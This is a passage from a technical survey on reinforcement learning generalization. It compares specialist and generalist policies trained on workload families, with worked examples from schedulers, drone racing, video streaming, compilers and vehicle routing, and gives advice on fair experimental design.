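| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalized better than the schemes designed for generalization. Their results are good evidence that these schemes were hard to train, but weaker evidence that they don't help once training works. Three of the four specialised combinations often failed to learn even the default task, so their low test scores are weak evidence about generalization. The fourth, EPOpt with PPO, beat plain PPO on all three measures. Nearly all of its 15-point gain in interpolation came from Pendulum and Hopper, and plain PPO had scored zero on the default Pendulum task.

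Test settings outside the training range need not be harder. On MountainCar, A2C scored 79.8 on default, 84.1 on interpolation and 89.7 on extrapolation, probably because the Extreme version contains many cars with a strong push, which reach the hilltop easily. In general, though, the researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on Deterministic would struggle on Random and fail on Extreme, and the size of the average drop partly reflects that choice. A better reference is the policy trained and tested on Extreme, which the researchers left out of the three summary numbers.

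Later work has tested more factors, each over a range of levels instead of at a single extreme. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) added noise to observations, actions and physical parameters at every step, and separately tested parameters that change only between episodes. They increased each disturbance gradually and measured the area under the curve of test scores, so the result depends less on the choice of one extreme. For a simulated walking robot trained with PPO and no added noise, the average return fell from 3,724 to 938 as observation noise rose from 0 to 0.4. The same range of noise in the physical parameters reduced it only from 3,756 to 2,529. The two noise scales aren't strictly comparable, but a test of physical parameters alone would have missed the larger drop.

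### Recorded traffic and synthetic patterns

Two recent tests of learned schedulers made opposite choices between realistic traffic and large, well-defined shifts.

*(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler for serverless computing, in which customers supply short functions and the cloud provider runs them on demand. The scheduler assigns each function to one of 50 processor cores and decides how long it may run before another takes a turn. The researchers trained it on two minutes of midnight traffic (8,285 function calls) from a Microsoft Azure trace, then tested it without retraining on traffic from the following midnight, from noon on the training day and from an evening nine days later.

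This design can show whether a policy withstands ordinary variation in real traffic on one platform, but it provides little evidence about other platforms or sudden surges. The evening window averaged about 4,500 calls a minute, only 10% more than the training window.

The noon window may also not have been fully held out. An early experiment that helped the researchers decide which scheduling mechanisms to include used 9,463 functions, the same number as the noon test. If both used the same traffic, that traffic had already influenced the design, although the policy never trained on it.

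A second set of tests kept the same three windows and changed the functions. The original functions all did the same kind of calculation. In the new mixture, 70% of functions were of that kind, 20% mostly used memory and 10% waited for input or output. Keeping the arrivals fixed was a good choice because it separates the effect of function type from the effect of traffic.

On these mixtures, the policy trained to minimise running time beat a first-in, first-out rule by 9–11%. The whole advantage came from the input/output functions, which made up 10% of calls but about 79% of running time. On the other two types of function, the first-in, first-out rule was 2–11% better. The policy trained to minimise waiting time did worse than CFS, a standard Linux scheduler, on both waiting time and running time in all three mixtures. Without a specialist trained on the mixtures to compare it with, it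 is hard to tell whether this policy transferred badly or was weak to begin with.

*REACH* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests a policy that assigns computing jobs to idle graphics cards in people's own computers. The researchers trained the policy in simulation on synthetic days with distinct phases, such as an afternoon peak and an overnight batch. They then tested it on four new synthetic patterns: uniform, sinusoidal, bursty and Poisson (where jobs arrive at random and independently of one another). Because these are different workload families with known generators, the shifts are larger and easier to describe than a change of date.

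The policy completed 62.3% of jobs on its training pattern and 49.7% on the bursty one, its lowest score. Yu and colleagues describe this performance as stable and conclude that the policy hasn't overfitted to one type of traffic. But they report only their own policy's scores on the new patterns, with no specialist or simple rule for comparison, so 49.7% could be close to the best achievable or far below it. They also report that at least 98.5% of completed jobs met their deadlines, but between 38% and 51% of all jobs missed them.

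A stronger study would use both synthetic families, to control the distribution shift, and recorded traffic, to check realism. It would also include a specialist and a fixed rule in the comparison on every test workload.

### Equal training

Comparing specialists with a generalist is also difficult because "equal training" can mean two things. Suppose there are M families and each specialist trains for b steps. The generalist can train for b steps, so that every policy gets the same amount of training, or for Mb steps, so that each family gets as much training as it does with its specialist.

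With b steps, the generalist gets only b/M steps on each family, which favours the specialists. This comparison suits someone who has compute for only one training run and must decide how narrow to make it. With Mb steps, the generalist trains on each family for as many steps as that family's specialist did, and can also learn from the other families. This comparison suits someone with a fixed total budget who must choose between one policy and M.

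*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) compares one shared policy with a separate policy for each phase, in environments whose rules change between known phases. With a total budget of B and M phases, each specialist gets only about B/M. Changing the budget, or how much the phases differ, could reverse the ranking. The specialists also take over from one another within an episode, which doesn't happen when each episode has one workload, so the effects may differ in size in that setting.

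Some researchers train every policy until it stops improving instead of setting a fixed training budget. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods with several policies typically assume either a fixed budget or full convergence for each one. Training to convergence avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the policies may then receive very different amounts of training.

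A comparison should also report both the amount of experience and the amount of computation, since matching one can leave a large difference in the other. In the robot study, the researchers matched the amount of data, but 16 single-task runs needed 2.9 times as many gradient steps as one run on 16 tasks for a similar improvement.

### Equal tuning, networks and observations

Tuning can favour one side just as training can. An experimenter who tries 30 learning rates for the generalist but uses default settings for the specialists is partly measuring the effect of the extra tuning. Packer and colleagues searched a grid of settings for every algorithm and kept the settings that did best on the version used for training. Tuning on the Extreme version would have given the policies information about the test.

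The choice of network also affects the results. In the Packer experiments, PPO's interpolation score was 70.6 with a feed-forward network and 41.0 with a recurrent one, a larger difference than many transfer effects. Three specialists together have three times as many parameters as one generalist of the same size, so a larger generalist is worth training as a check. More capacity doesn't always help, though. In the 2019 study by Zhao and colleagues, networks with 16 units per layer often generalized better than networks with 64.

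All policies should also have the same observations. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trains a robot hand to manipulate ten objects. In its well-matched comparison, ten specialists trained for 1,000 updates each, and a multi-task policy trained for 10,000 updates across all ten objects with the same observations, rewards and network settings. In its poorly matched comparison, a separate generalist learned from recordings of the specialists' successful attempts and reached 68.3% success, 26 points below the specialists' average.

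The 26-point gap can't be attributed to breadth alone, because the specialists had privileged information and human reference data, while this generalist had only the sensor readings available on a real robot. The multi-task policy is a fairer comparison. It ended at 56.0%, about 38 points below the specialists, although its score was taken at the end of training and the specialists' average comes from a separate evaluation.

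A generalist that receives a label identifying the current family can in principle copy every specialist, as Loussouarn and colleagues prove for their phases, so any remaining gap comes from learning. But according to the 2024 study of behaviour-specific context, direct access to the context has not always helped in earlier experiments. The safest course is to train the generalist both with and without the label.

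### Checkpoints, untouched families and a second simulator

Training produces a series of saved policies, or checkpoints, and the experimenter has to choose which one to test. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the held-out family turns that family into tuning data, which can have a large effect on the result. When Zhao and colleagues followed the walking robot through training in 2019, its training and test scores improved together at first, and then the policy began to overfit. An experimenter could use the test curve to stop training at its peak, but nobody can do that for a workload that hasn't arrived yet.

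Training return is also an unreliable guide. Across seven variants of PPO, it was negatively correlated with test performance in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. With only seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be individually significant, and only three of the 18 negative correlations do. Their consistent direction is still a reason not to choose policies by training return alone.

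A fair way to choose a checkpoint is to set aside validation contexts from each policy's own training families and fix the selection rule in advance. This may miss the checkpoint that transfers best, but it uses only information available before deployment.

A held-out family becomes less reliable as a test the more it is used. Each time researchers look at a test score and then adjust the reward or the network, they fit the design a little more closely to that test. They can check for this with a second family that nobody scores until the design is final.

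The simulator can be another shared weakness. A policy may exploit a simplification, such as replicas that always take exactly the same time to start, and will benefit from it in every test in that simulator. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator omits detailed network behaviour and propose testing in a more detailed one or on real systems. Running a fixed rule in both simulators helps to interpret a drop in the policy's score. If the rule's score falls as much, the second simulator may just be harder.

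### Pretrained models

For a pretrained model, "held-out" usually means absent from the data used in the reinforcement learning under study. The robot study tested six objects, including knives and wine bottles, that appeared in none of its training sets, but the pretraining data may have included similar objects. Experimenters can search the pretraining data, if it is available, or write new test tasks after that data was collected.

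A pretrained model also starts with a score above zero. The robot researchers chose training sets on which the base policy succeeded about 30% of the time, so that larger sets would not also be easier. Their results therefore don't cover tasks on which the model makes no progress at the start.

The base score is also the only way to detect that training has made a policy worse, because without it a reader might mistake the remaining success for transfer. One method that updated the whole model during training on 64 tasks lowered success on unseen objects by 10.6 points from the base policy's level. Updating only the part that generates movements lowered it by 2.2 points.

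### A complete design for three families

The server-scaling problem is small enough to describe in full. Its three workload families are random-walk traffic, a noisy daily cycle compressed into an hour, and sudden spikes. All three stay between 30 and 250 requests a minute and have the same average rate, so that they differ mainly in arrival pattern.

Each specialist trains on one family for a million steps. The generalist trains on an equal mixture of the three families for three million steps, with a checkpoint saved after one million. The checkpoint matches each specialist in total steps, and the final version matches it in steps per family, so a single run provides both comparisons. The learning rate is constant so that the checkpoint does not fall partway through a schedule. All four policies use PPO, the same network and the same six observations, and none receives a family label.

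The experimenter tries 12 tuning configurations for each policy, then selects the configuration and checkpoint using 50 validation hours from each of that policy's own training families. The fixed rule adds a replica when processor load passes an upper threshold and removes one when load drops below a lower threshold. The experimenter calibrates those thresholds on the generalist's mixture, also with 12 trials.

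The main test runs every policy on the same 200 new hours from each family, so that the results can be paired. Further tests change one factor at a time. For example, some raise the spikes to 250, 300 and 350 requests a minute, and others keep ordinary spikes but slow down replica start-up. The fourth family is recorded traffic from a real service, which the experimenter uses only once, at the end. A second simulator then replays all the test hours.

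The final runs use 20 new random seeds per policy, or 80 training runs in total. The main analysis compares the fully trained generalist with the specialist on each of the three families. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ, with a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, the number of runs per policy is about

n = 2(2.39 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 21σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Twenty runs can therefore detect a difference of about one standard deviation. In the server-scaling experiment of Zhang and colleagues, that was 12.8 bad steps out of 240 on the training pattern. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 80 runs per policy, so a short pilot to estimate σ is worth the cost.

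| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Each specialist against the two visiting specialists, on its home family | How much performance is lost by training on a different arrival pattern? |
| Generalist after three million steps against each specialist | Does sharing one policy cost performance when every family gets equal training? |
| Generalist after one million steps against each specialist | How much does breadth cost when there is time for only one short run? |
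| Generalist against all three specialists, on recorded traffic | Does varied training help on a workload that none of the policies trained on? |
| Every learned policy against the fixed rule, in every column | Is the learned policy worth using, and is the test itself harder? |
| Every policy in both simulators | Do the results depend on quirks of the training simulator? |

The experimenter should report the scores of all three specialists on the recorded traffic. Picking only the best one afterward would give the specialists three chances to score well and the generalist only one.

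The design tests the generalist on only one new family, the recorded traffic, because the generalist trains on all three synthetic families. The experimenter could fix this weakness with 60 more runs, by training three more generalists, each on two of the synthetic families, and testing each on the third.

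## The case for training one policy on many workload families

When a reinforcement learner trains on one workload, a shortcut that works only there earns the same return as a skill that works everywhere, and the shortcut is often easier to learn. On a smooth daily traffic cycle, for example, a rise in the request rate nearly always continues, so a scaling policy can treat any rise as the start of a long climb without losing return. If the training mixture also includes spiky traffic, this habit wastes money on idle replicas after every spike, so the policy has to learn to use a better signal.

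Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained drone-racing policies on one racetrack each. Each policy receives the relative positions of the next two gates, which in principle is enough to fly a new track. But when the researchers added a gate directly on the path one policy already flew, the drone cleared the gate and then crashed. Another policy turned right at the start of a new track, where it should have turned left, because its training track began with a right turn. Each policy had apparently memorised one sequence of observations and actions.

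### Uncertainty about the environment

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains formally why a few training contexts are not enough. In its example, a robot zookeeper trains in several zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn the training maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best strategy in every training zoo. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in new zoos, even though peeking was never the best strategy in training.

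The map does show where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But a few training maps are consistent with several ways of reading maps, and these disagree about the new zoo. Ghosh and colleagues treat the correct reading as a hidden part of the state. Let D be the evidence from the training contexts, P(M) a prior over possible environments M, and P(M | D) the posterior. Each M is a hypothesis about how all the contexts work, not a single context. They then define a new decision problem, the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Every episode begins with a draw of M from P(M | D), and the agent acts in M until the episode ends without being told which M it is in. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this problem:

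J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D].

The random draw represents only the agent's ignorance, since there is a single true environment (*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, 2025).

A second example shows how much this can matter. An agent has to name the type of clothing in an image, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. The standard algorithm DQN learns to give one label per image, so when it is wrong about a new image it repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose the evidence makes a new image 64% likely to be a shirt and 36% likely to be a coat. An agent with memory should guess shirt and then coat, for an average of 0.36 wrong guesses. An agent without memory should guess at random. If it picks label y with probability π(y), its expected number of wrong guesses is

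Σ p(y) (1/π(y) − 1),

which is smallest when π(y) is proportional to √p(y). Here that means guessing shirt 57% of the time and coat 43%, for an average of 0.96 wrong guesses. An agent that always says shirt will never finish 36% of such episodes.

Training in more contexts helps because it narrows the posterior over possible environments. For example, a robot trained in enough zoos learns to read maps reliably. Once a single policy is optimal in every environment that remains possible, it no longer matters which one is real, so ordinary training is enough. A policy that is optimal in most of them, but not all, can still do badly on average.

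The argument also supports changing the training algorithm when contexts are scarce. Ghosh and colleagues propose LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline.

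Variety in training also can't help a policy that can't distinguish contexts requiring opposite actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* contrasts small changes in mass or friction, which one policy can handle nearly optimally, with a reversed motor, which makes the same command have the opposite effect. In the second case, the policy has to infer the context from what happens during the episode.

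### CoinRun and the number of training levels

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues had already measured the effect of adding contexts, using a game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and an episode ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches the 1,000-step limit.

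The agents trained with PPO, either on a fixed set of levels or on an unlimited supply, from which they saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of levels changed. The experiment used two networks, one with three convolutional layers and one deeper, and was repeated five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
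|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the three-layer network and the deeper one both did about 33 points worse on new levels than on training levels. Training on 16,000 levels cut the gap to under 2 points, but it also lowered performance on the training levels, by about 10 points for the three-layer network and only about 1 for the deeper one.

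The number of training levels needed depends on the game. Agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes solved 99.2% of those mazes but only 87.5% of new ones. With about 128,000 training mazes, the gap disappeared. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, adding training levels eventually raised the training score too, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones.

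*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) found that robots learning navigation by imitation succeeded more often in unfamiliar places when trained on recordings from more locations, while more recordings from the same locations made almost no difference.

Training on more contexts removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some of them. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every level, so training on more of these levels would not discourage a policy from always heading right. A later test with relocated coins exposed this weakness.

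### A pumped-storage plant

Training on varied workloads might help even when the deployment workload itself is available for training. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports a case from electricity trading. A pumped-storage plant pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through a turbine when electricity is expensive. The simulated plant can generate or consume up to 100 megawatts and trades in two markets. A planning policy commits to an amount for each hour of the next day. During that day, a dispatch policy can depart from the commitment by up to 10 megawatts in each five-minute interval, and the plant is paid or charged the real-time price for the difference.

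Each policy needs the other for its training, because the dispatch policy needs a schedule to depart from and the planner's earnings depend on how the dispatch policy carries out the planner's schedules. Park and colleagues first trained the dispatch policy on seven classes of artificial schedule. Four classes respond to forecast prices, for example by pumping in the cheapest hours and generating in the most expensive. The other three ignore prices, and one of them leaves the plant idle all day. The schedule generator builds each schedule hour by hour so that the plant can deliver it.

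The researchers next trained the planner with the dispatch policy frozen. In a second round, they retrained the dispatch policy on the seven artificial classes plus 2,000 schedules from a trained planner. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical policy on the planner's schedules alone, which seems sensible because the dispatch policy receives only those schedules in use.

The researchers tested both policies on a common benchmark of 30 simulated days from each class, which in effect gives two rows of a train-by-test table. They could not compare the policies by their training curves, because each curve shows earnings on that policy's own mixture of schedules, and one mixture may be more profitable. Total plant revenue would also mislead, since each dispatch policy has a planner trained around it, and the planner can compensate for weak dispatch by choosing schedules that need less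 correction.

The policy trained on mixed workloads earned $260 a day more than the narrowly trained one. It earned more in all seven classes that give the dispatch policy any choice (the eighth is presumably the idle day, when small departures from zero are physically impossible). Even on the planner's own schedules, which the narrow policy was trained on, the mixed policy earned $261 a day more.

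Park and colleagues apply a sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size. If the two policies were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any class, and the mixed policy would win all seven with probability (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.008. Including the chance that the other policy wins all seven doubles this to 0.016. The calculation assumes that the seven results are independent. If the same two trained policies are compared in every class, as the description suggests, one lucky or unlucky training run could decide all seven results. The test would then be good evidence that one policy is better than the other, but much weaker evidence that mixed training is better.

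Park and colleagues conclude that the artificial schedules act as a regularizer, keeping the policy from fitting the quirks of its training data. This is plausible, since 2,000 stored schedules may be few enough to overfit. But a broadly trained policy can beat a specialist on the specialist's own workload only if the specialist's training left room for improvement, and here it seems to have left a lot. In a separate test, the mixed policy earned only $167 a day more than a controller that followed the planner's schedule. If that figure can be compared with the mixed policy's lead over the narrow one, the narrow policy did worse than a controller that made no trades of its own. Better tuning might then have closed much of the gap between the two policies.

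The study's prices are also synthetic, and its benchmark uses the same classes as the mixed training. The result therefore describes performance on those classes and provides no evidence about unfamiliar schedules.

### Drone racing on unfamiliar tracks

The drone study tests new contexts. Green and colleagues trained a generalist in 96 simulated environments at once, replacing a track when the policy stopped improving on it. Their track generator draws a smooth closed curve through random points and places gates along it, so every track has at least one smooth route.

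They tested policies on 40 unseen tracks, 31 from the same generator and nine designed by people. Their generalization score combines reliability and speed:

S = (1/N) Σ success / lap time,

where N is the number of tracks and success is 1 for a completed lap without a crash and 0 otherwise. A policy that finished every track in five seconds would score 0.2, and one that did so on half the tracks would score 0.1. The generalist scored 0.1652, the best earlier method 0.0222 and single-track policies 0.0003. The generalist's success rate was 69.8%, against 2.4% for the earlier method and zero for the single-track policies. The earlier method's two figures don't fit together, because at its usual lap times of about five seconds or more, a score of 0.0222 requires a success rate of at least 11%. Its exact margin of defeat is therefore unclear, but the generalist is far ahead on either measure.

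The researchers also compared the generalist with specialists trained on four of the human-designed tracks. The simulated lap times, in seconds, were as follows.

| Track | Generalist | Specialist for that track | Extra time for generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 | 4.10 | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 2.34 | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 | 4.70 | 9% |

Green and colleagues report that the generalist is 14.52% slower than the specialists on average, but they divide each difference by the generalist's lap time. Dividing by the specialists' times, as is usual, makes the generalist 18% slower. The generalist had never trained on these tracks, so the gap reflects imperfect transfer rather than a loss caused by broader training. On real drones, it completed all four tracks without a crash.

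The generalist is also a good starting point for building specialists. Fine-tuning it on a single track took 23.19% of the iterations needed to train a specialist from scratch, and produced faster laps. However, the generalist itself trained for 500 million steps, while a specialist converges in about 25 million. On those figures, fine-tuning would make up for the generalist's training steps after about 26 tracks, though the faster laps might justify training a generalist for fewer tracks if lap time is the main concern.

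The kind of variety seems to matter too. When the researchers placed training gates at random instead of along a smooth curve, the best score fell by half, to 0.0807. They attribute this to random tracks being impossible to fly or teaching little. Part of the drop may also be because most of the test tracks came from the smooth-curve generator.

### Robot training on up to 144 tasks

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* examines whether training on more varied tasks still helps a model that has already had broad pretraining. The researchers took a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements, and trained it with reinforcement learning on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 simulated pick-up tasks, each pairing a household object with a scene.

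The study compared three training methods. The first trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The second leaves the model unchanged but trains a critic, a network that estimates how well an action will turn out, and uses it to choose among 32 actions the model proposes. The third uses a critic to update the model.

On the training tasks, broad training nearly matched the single-task experts with far fewer gradient steps.

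On new tasks, variety in training made a much larger difference. Training on a single task made the model worse than the base policy on unfamiliar objects. With more training tasks, the methods that used a critic beat the base policy by up to 58 points in new scenes and 39 points on new objects. Imitating successes helped much less, so the benefit of variety depended on the training algorithm.

The gains on new objects also depended on how closely those objects resembled the training objects. With a critic, training on a spatula helped the robot pick up a knife more than training on a box did. On wine bottles, the second method improved from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and gained bottle-shaped objects such as soap dispensers. The third method reached only 12%, well below the base policy, although it did better on most other objects.

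### How far the benefits extend

Most of these tests stay close to the training mixture. CoinRun's test levels and most of the drone tracks come from the same generators as the training contexts, and the robot's new tasks all involve picking up household objects. Green and colleagues say they have not yet characterised how their generalist performs on other families of tracks or with moving gates and new obstacles.

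Broad training has been less successful when the tasks have less in common. The robot researchers repeated their experiment on LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks often differ in layout, movement and goal. Training on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on 25 held-out tasks. On the training tasks, the gap between the broadly trained policy and single-task experts was wider than in the pick-up experiment.

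Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained policies to get simulated humanoid robots back on their feet after a fall. He trained each policy on six of seven robots and tested it on the seventh, with ten training runs for each held-out robot. Success was 72% when Wolfgang was the held-out robot, but only 17–42% for the other six.

He then varied the number of training robots. Success on Wolfgang rose from 37% with one to 86% with four, and then levelled off. But training on three robots of very different builds, with none in between, gave at most 16%. Spraggett concludes that variety helps only when the training robots cover the range of builds without large gaps. The low score may also be due to NUGUS, one of the three robots. Policies trained only on NUGUS mostly failed to learn to get up, so including it may have used up training time without producing much that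 transferred. Training on three equally different but easier robots would help to separate the two explanations.

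## The case for training specialists on the target workload

Every workload family in a training mixture takes up training that could have gone to the others. NUGUS may have done this among Spraggett's robots. An operator who knows which workload a policy will run on can avoid this by training it on that workload alone.

The case is strongest when families call for conflicting behaviour. Suppose a mixture gives family j the weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. Training on the mixture maximizes

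J(π) = Σ w_j R_j(π),

but an operator whose target is family k cares only about R_k(π). A change to the policy that gains a points on the target and costs the other families b points on average raises J only if

w_k a > (1 − w_k) b.

With a target weight of 0.1, a change that gains 5 points on the target would lower the mixed-training objective if it also reduced performance on the other families by more than about 0.56 points on average. A policy that can tell the families apart may avoid this trade-off. That is harder for a congestion controller that must behave differently when few senders share a link than when many do, but cannot count the senders.

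Mixed training also devotes episodes to cases that may never occur. In the same example, nine training episodes in ten come from families other than the target. Variety can also slow learning. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *GENET* that each update typically uses only 20 to 50 sampled network environments. If the range of environments is wide, successive batches can differ sharply and push the policy in different directions.

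One study trained policies for video streaming, congestion control and load balancing on narrow, medium and wide ranges of network conditions, then tested each policy on new conditions from its own range. The policies' lead over hand-written rules shrank quickly as the range widened. This fits the case for specialists, but the test range widened along with the training range, and the added conditions may leave less room to beat a good rule. Testing the widely trained policies on the narrow range would show whether the wider training or the added test conditions reduced the lead.

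Finally, a live system supplies training cases in their true proportions, including odd ones that nobody would think to put in a simulator.

### The Puffer trial

A large experiment in 2019 tested the value of such data. For *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) built Puffer, a free website that streams live television. Like other streaming services, Puffer cuts video into short chunks, which in its case last about two seconds, and stores each chunk in several versions of different size and quality. An algorithm chooses which version to send next. A larger version looks better but is more likely to arrive late and stall the video.

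Puffer assigned each viewing session to an algorithm at random, without telling the viewer which. The main comparison lasted about eight months and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video. The table gives the share of time that video stalled and a standard measure of picture quality (higher is better).

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video is in the viewer's buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
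| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using the average of recent network speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a predictor trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Only Fugu consistently beat BBA, the oldest and simplest method, on both stalling and picture quality. Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but that difference could be chance, because the 95% intervals on stall rates extended at least 13% either side of the average. Pensieve's picture quality was lower than BBA's. Pensieve's developers had earlier reported that it outperformed BBA and both MPC methods in emulation, where software imitates a network by replaying recorded speeds, and in smaller tests on real networks.

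The clearest evidence for training on the target workload comes from a second version of Fugu, which Yan and colleagues trained in an emulator. On the live site, it performed far worse than every other algorithm, including the ordinary Fugu. The two versions differed in where their training data came from, so comparing them shows the effect of that difference much more clearly than comparing Fugu with Pensieve.

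Fugu's learned part is a predictor, however, and a conventional planner makes the decisions. For each version of an upcoming chunk, the predictor estimates how long delivery will take, as a probability distribution over 21 time intervals. Its inputs include the proposed chunk's size, the sizes and delivery times of the last eight chunks, and statistics from the server's network connection. The planner then scores each possible chunk by

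quality − λ × |change in quality| − μ × stall time,

with λ = 1 and μ = 100. It finds the best plan for the next five chunks, sends the first, and plans again.

The predictor learned by supervised learning, using every past delivery as an example with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on the live site would have been much slower, because it must detect how a slightly different choice changes a very noisy outcome. Yan and colleagues calculate that about two years of video is needed to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%.

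The trial therefore supports learning from deployment data, but gives less support to specialists trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers retrained Pensieve in simulation on network speeds recorded from Puffer sessions. It improved, but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu in a month-long comparison in early 2020. Replaying recorded speeds omits much of how a real connection behaves, such as how speed depends on chunk size. Pensieve was also at a disadvantage because it optimized the amount of data sent per second and, unlike the other algorithms, had no information about the picture quality of each chunk.

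A specialist can remain effective for months without retraining, despite the common worry that its target workload will drift. Fugu's designers retrained its predictor every day on the previous two weeks of data, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well. The designers suspect that the predictors would go stale eventually.

### Compiler optimization

A compiler can shrink a program by applying a sequence of transformations, called passes, and the best sequence varies from program to program. In *CompilerGym*, Cummins, Wasti and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents to choose 45 passes in a row for LLVM, a widely used compiler system. They trained one agent on each of three datasets: random C programs generated by Csmith, open-source programs from GitHub, and code from the machine-learning library TensorFlow. A score above 1 means the agent produced smaller code than -Oz, LLVM's own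 setting for reducing code size.

| Trained on | Csmith | GitHub | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 1.245 | 0.984 | 0.932 |
| GitHub | 0.567 | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| TensorFlow | 0.723 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

Each agent did best on the dataset it was trained on and could do much worse on others. The GitHub agent scored 0.567 on Csmith programs, compared with 1.245 for the Csmith agent. The Csmith agent scored only 0.097 on programs from llvm-stress, another random generator, so an agent may not transfer even between broadly similar workloads.

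Comparing agents within a column gives weaker support for specialists. Both agents trained on other datasets beat the GitHub agent on GitHub programs, although the Csmith agent's lead of 0.003 is negligible and the table has no error bars. The GitHub agent's own best score was on GitHub programs mainly because it did even worse on the other two datasets. Cummins and colleagues take the results as a reason to train on many kinds of program, but they did not train a generalist to test this.

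### Vehicle routing

*Improving Generalization of Neural Vehicle Routing Problem Solvers* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) directly compares three specialists with a generalist. All are versions of POMO, a neural network that uses reinforcement learning to build routes one stop at a time. One specialist trained on maps with evenly spread stops, one on maps with clustered stops, and one on maps that mix the two. The generalist, AMDKD, learned from all three kinds of map, with three pretrained specialists as its teachers.

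The researchers tested the models on the travelling salesman problem (the shortest tour through every stop) and a version with vehicles of limited capacity, each with 50 and 100 stops and three arrangements. The matching specialist outperformed the generalist in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The optimality gaps for the 100-stop travelling salesman problem, in percent, were as follows:

| Trained on | Even | Clustered | Mixed |
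|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.17 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Clustered | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.34 |
| All three, AMDKD | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| All three, separate decoders | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

On average, the generalist's gap is 0.10 percentage points wider than the matching specialist's, while the gap of a specialist trained for the wrong arrangement is 0.74 points wider. If the three arrangements are equally likely, an operator should choose a specialist only when at least about 87% sure which arrangement will come up. The study's wider averages are consistent with this, since the generalist beat all the specialists on both problems over six arrangements, three of them new to every model.

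The last row of the table shows results for the design that Xiao and colleagues propose, in which one shared network processes the map and three small decoders, one per training arrangement, select the stops. This model matched or beat the specialist in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so the way AMDKD combined the arrangements caused much of its loss. The new design does get some help, because it uses a few sample maps from the test arrangement to pick the best of its three decoders.

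### Reasoning in language models

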